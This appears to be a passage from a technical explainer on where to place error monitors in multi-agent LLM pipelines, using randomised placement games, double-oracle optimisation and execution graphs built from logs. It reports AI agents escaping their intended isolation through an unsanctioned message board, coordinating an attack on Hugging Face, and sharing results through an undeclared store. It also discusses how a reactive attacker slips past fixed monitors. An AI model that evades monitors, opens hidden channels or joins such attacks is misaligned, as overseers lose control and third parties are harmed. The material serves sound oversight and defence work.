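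| Source of the error | Writer | Executor | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Researcher A or B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Researcher C | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Writer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Executor | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average, sources equally likely | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Both random plans guarantee 40%, and no plan with one monitor can guarantee more. To prove this, suppose the error begins at Researcher A with probability 0.4, at Researcher B with probability 0.4, and at the Executor with probability 0.2. Then:

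- A monitor on A or on B detects 40% of errors.
- A monitor on the Writer detects 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.
- A monitor on the Executor detects 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 40%.
- A monitor on the Planner or on Researcher C detects none.

A random plan's detection rate against this mix of sources is an average of these figures, so it can't exceed 40%. Every plan therefore detects at most 40% of errors from at least one of A, B and the Executor, because a plan that detected more than 40% from all three would also detect more than 40% from the mix.

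The mix works because no single monitor covers those three sources well. *A Network Monitoring Game with Heterogeneous Component Criticality Levels* (2019) uses a stricter version of this idea, in which an attacker picks randomly among components, each of which needs its own sensor.

Plan 1 is the better choice here because it does at least as well as plan 2 for every source. It also protects against a source that reacts, with almost the same average as a fixed monitor on the Writer. Including the researchers helps when errors travel less easily. If every arrow transmits with probability 0.37, plan 1 guarantees 28%, while the best plan guarantees 32% by monitoring the Executor 32% of the time, the Writer 47%, and A and B about 10% each. A fixed monitor on the Executor would guarantee only 14%. At 0.92, that fixed monitor guarantees 85%, and the best random plan guarantees 86%.

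Randomizing the placement cannot lower the best guarantee, because a fixed placement is a random plan that always makes the same choice. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes this point for a related game. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes games of this kind for AI oversight and lists earlier uses, including patrol schedules for the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport.

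The overseer should make a new draw for each run and keep the result where no agent can read it. If the Executor makes an error in each of five runs, and the overseer makes a new draw each time under plan 1, the monitor has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of detecting at least one error. If the overseer draws once and uses that placement for all five runs, the monitor has a 60% chance of missing every error. Even with new draws, an attacker who needs only one successful run has a 60% chance of avoiding detection on the first attempt.

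Whether the overseer needs to randomize also depends on what they want to detect. If only the final order can do harm, a fixed monitor on the Executor is enough. The 40% figure applies when the overseer wants to detect errors anywhere in the pipeline, for example because several agents can act on the outside world.

### Finding random plans for larger systems

Haghtalab and colleagues considered only fixed placements. *Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion* (Tang, 2018) extends the problem to random placements. Here the defender wins if the outbreak stays below a chosen size or if a monitor detects it before it reaches a second, usually smaller size. The gap between the two sizes allows time to respond. The attacker can also change the transmission probabilities of a few connections within set limits.

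The best random plan is the solution to a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, with one variable for each possible placement. A large system has far too many placements for anyone to write the whole program down. Tang uses a method called double oracle that considers only a few placements at a time:

1. Start with one placement and one attack.
2. Solve the game using only the placements and attacks on the list, which gives a random plan for each side.
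3. Add the placement that does best against the attacker's current plan.
4. Add the attack that does best against the defender's current plan.
5. Repeat until neither side can improve.

Step 3 is the standard problem of placing monitors when the sources have known probabilities, and Tang uses an approximation algorithm for it. Double oracle is fast if the best plan uses only a few placements, but Wilder (2017), in *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure*, notes that some games need every placement, so double oracle takes exponential time. Wilder's alternative tracks only how often each position has a monitor. It guarantees (1 − 1/e)² of the best worst-case value, or about 40% (unrelated to the 40% in the pipeline), less a small error. When there are few enough possible attacks to list, the guarantee can be 63%. Krause, Roper and Golovin,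 in *Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments*, also give an efficient algorithm with a near-optimal guarantee whenever detection is submodular for each attack.

### Agents connected through shared stores

All of these methods need an accurate graph. A role diagram shows which agent is supposed to send work to which, but agents can also affect one another through shared files, memory, accounts and tools.

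An attack by OpenAI agents in July 2026 shows that a pipeline diagram can omit channels the agents use to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board in about five days. Roughly 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The board was in a software repository that the agents installed packages from. As the investigators understand it, nobody had designed the repository to keep its users' activity separate.

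Some of these agents were influential. One sent about 10% of all task assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. A graph drawn from the intended design would have had no arrows between the agents. Each would have had a descendant count of 1 and a betweenness of 0, and any model of spread would have predicted that an error stays where it starts. No centrality measure could have identified the influential agent before the runs, because the agents created its position during them.

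The agents in that incident were looking for help, and most pipelines give agents less reason to do so. But a channel can form on a much smaller scale. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents had access to a scratch store that nobody had described as shared, and they found and used one another's results within 20 steps. Agents saved results about as often when no other agent could see the store, so the experiment does not establish that they wrote in order to be read. Because an ordinary saved result is enough to create a channel, an overseer who searches only for messages addressed to other agents could miss it.

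Separate task names or browser sessions don't guarantee that agents are isolated either. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) looked for possible channels between agents in public benchmarks. In one benchmark, agents had separate browser sessions but used the same accounts on the same websites, so one agent might see another's changes. The paper treats such cases only as possible channels, because a shared account doesn't prove that anything passed through it.

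Shared stores can also spread errors more readily than private ones. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports this for malicious content and describes how biased judgements in stored records can affect agents that read them later. In the parts-ordering pipeline, a wrong price saved to shared memory during one order could mislead the Planner on the next, which would create a cycle in the task graph even if the role diagram has none.

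### What a missing arrow changes

Suppose Researcher A saves supplier pages in a shared folder that the Executor reads, but the overseer's diagram doesn't show the folder. Any error passes through the folder unchanged, and the Executor accepts it with probability 0.5.

In the diagram, an error at Researcher A can reach the Executor only through the Writer, with probability 0.25, so a perfect monitor on the Writer should reduce that risk to zero. The actual risk is 0.625 without the monitor and 0.5 with it. The monitor works as intended, but most of the risk comes from a route missing from the diagram.

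The missing arrow has the opposite effect on detection. A monitor on the Executor now receives 62.5% of Researcher A's errors instead of 25%. In the independent cascade, an additional arrow gives errors another way to reach a monitor and never removes an existing one, so an incomplete graph can underestimate how many errors the monitors detect, and plan 1's 40% guarantee would still hold. But it can also greatly overestimate how much harm the monitors prevent, and an extra route may let an error do damage before a monitor detects it.

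### Building the graph from logs

An overseer can correct the diagram by recording what agents actually read and write. Each saved version of a file or memory entry becomes a node in the execution graph, with an arrow from the agent that wrote it and arrows to every agent that reads it. The store should keep this record itself, so that the record doesn't depend on agents reporting their own activity. Versions matter because an agent that read the folder before Researcher A changed it can't have picked up the new error. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares the resulting problems of timing, access and consistency to those of a distributed database.

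Summaries also need their own nodes in the graph. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes how toxic content can persist in transcripts and compressed memory. If software condenses a conversation before the next agent reads it, the summary may pass on an error even after the original message is gone.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that builds a graph of this kind while agents run. One layer contains lasting components such as tools, knowledge sources and memory. The other contains what happens during a run, including inputs, goals, decisions and actions. Arrows between the layers record when an agent uses a tool or reads and writes memory. An auditor can start at a suspicious action, trace it back to where the bad content entered, then trace forwards to whatever else that content affected. Li and colleagues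 reconstructed four staged attacks this way, including one in which false content stayed in memory between sessions. These cases show that the method can work, but they don't show how often it would miss a connection.

Drawing a shared store as a node also keeps the graph manageable. If 1,200 agents can all read and write the same store, connecting every pair directly would take about 1.4 million arrows, while connecting each agent to the store takes 2,400. The store then stands out as the most central node, and a single monitor there can inspect everything agents pass through it. In the July incident, that monitor would have had to inspect more than 500 messages and files an hour on average, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a person. The overseer might run the classifier on everything and send a random sample to a stronger reviewer.

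Removing a connection can take less work than monitoring it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* recommends giving agents separate stores unless they need to share, dividing any shared store into labelled areas, and recording who wrote each item. In the parts-ordering pipeline, the company could stop the Executor from reading Researcher A's folder, which would make the original diagram correct again.

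Logs record only the channels that agents have already used and that someone chose to log. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand transcripts and a copy of the main message board, but they report that a small fraction of the relevant communication was missing from their data and that agents had also used other, less important boards. An overseer should therefore draw a second graph from permissions, with an arrow wherever one agent could write something that another could read. The graph drawn from logs is better for estimating how ordinary errors spread, but the permissions graph is safer for worst-case planning because a source that reacts to the monitors may use a connection that no agent has used before.

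A recorded read doesn't prove that a stored item influenced an agent, since the agent may have ignored it. To measure the influence, the overseer can rewrite the item and rerun the later agents, as CAIR does with agents' outputs. The overseer can then give the store's arrows their own transmission probabilities and recalculate where to place the monitors.
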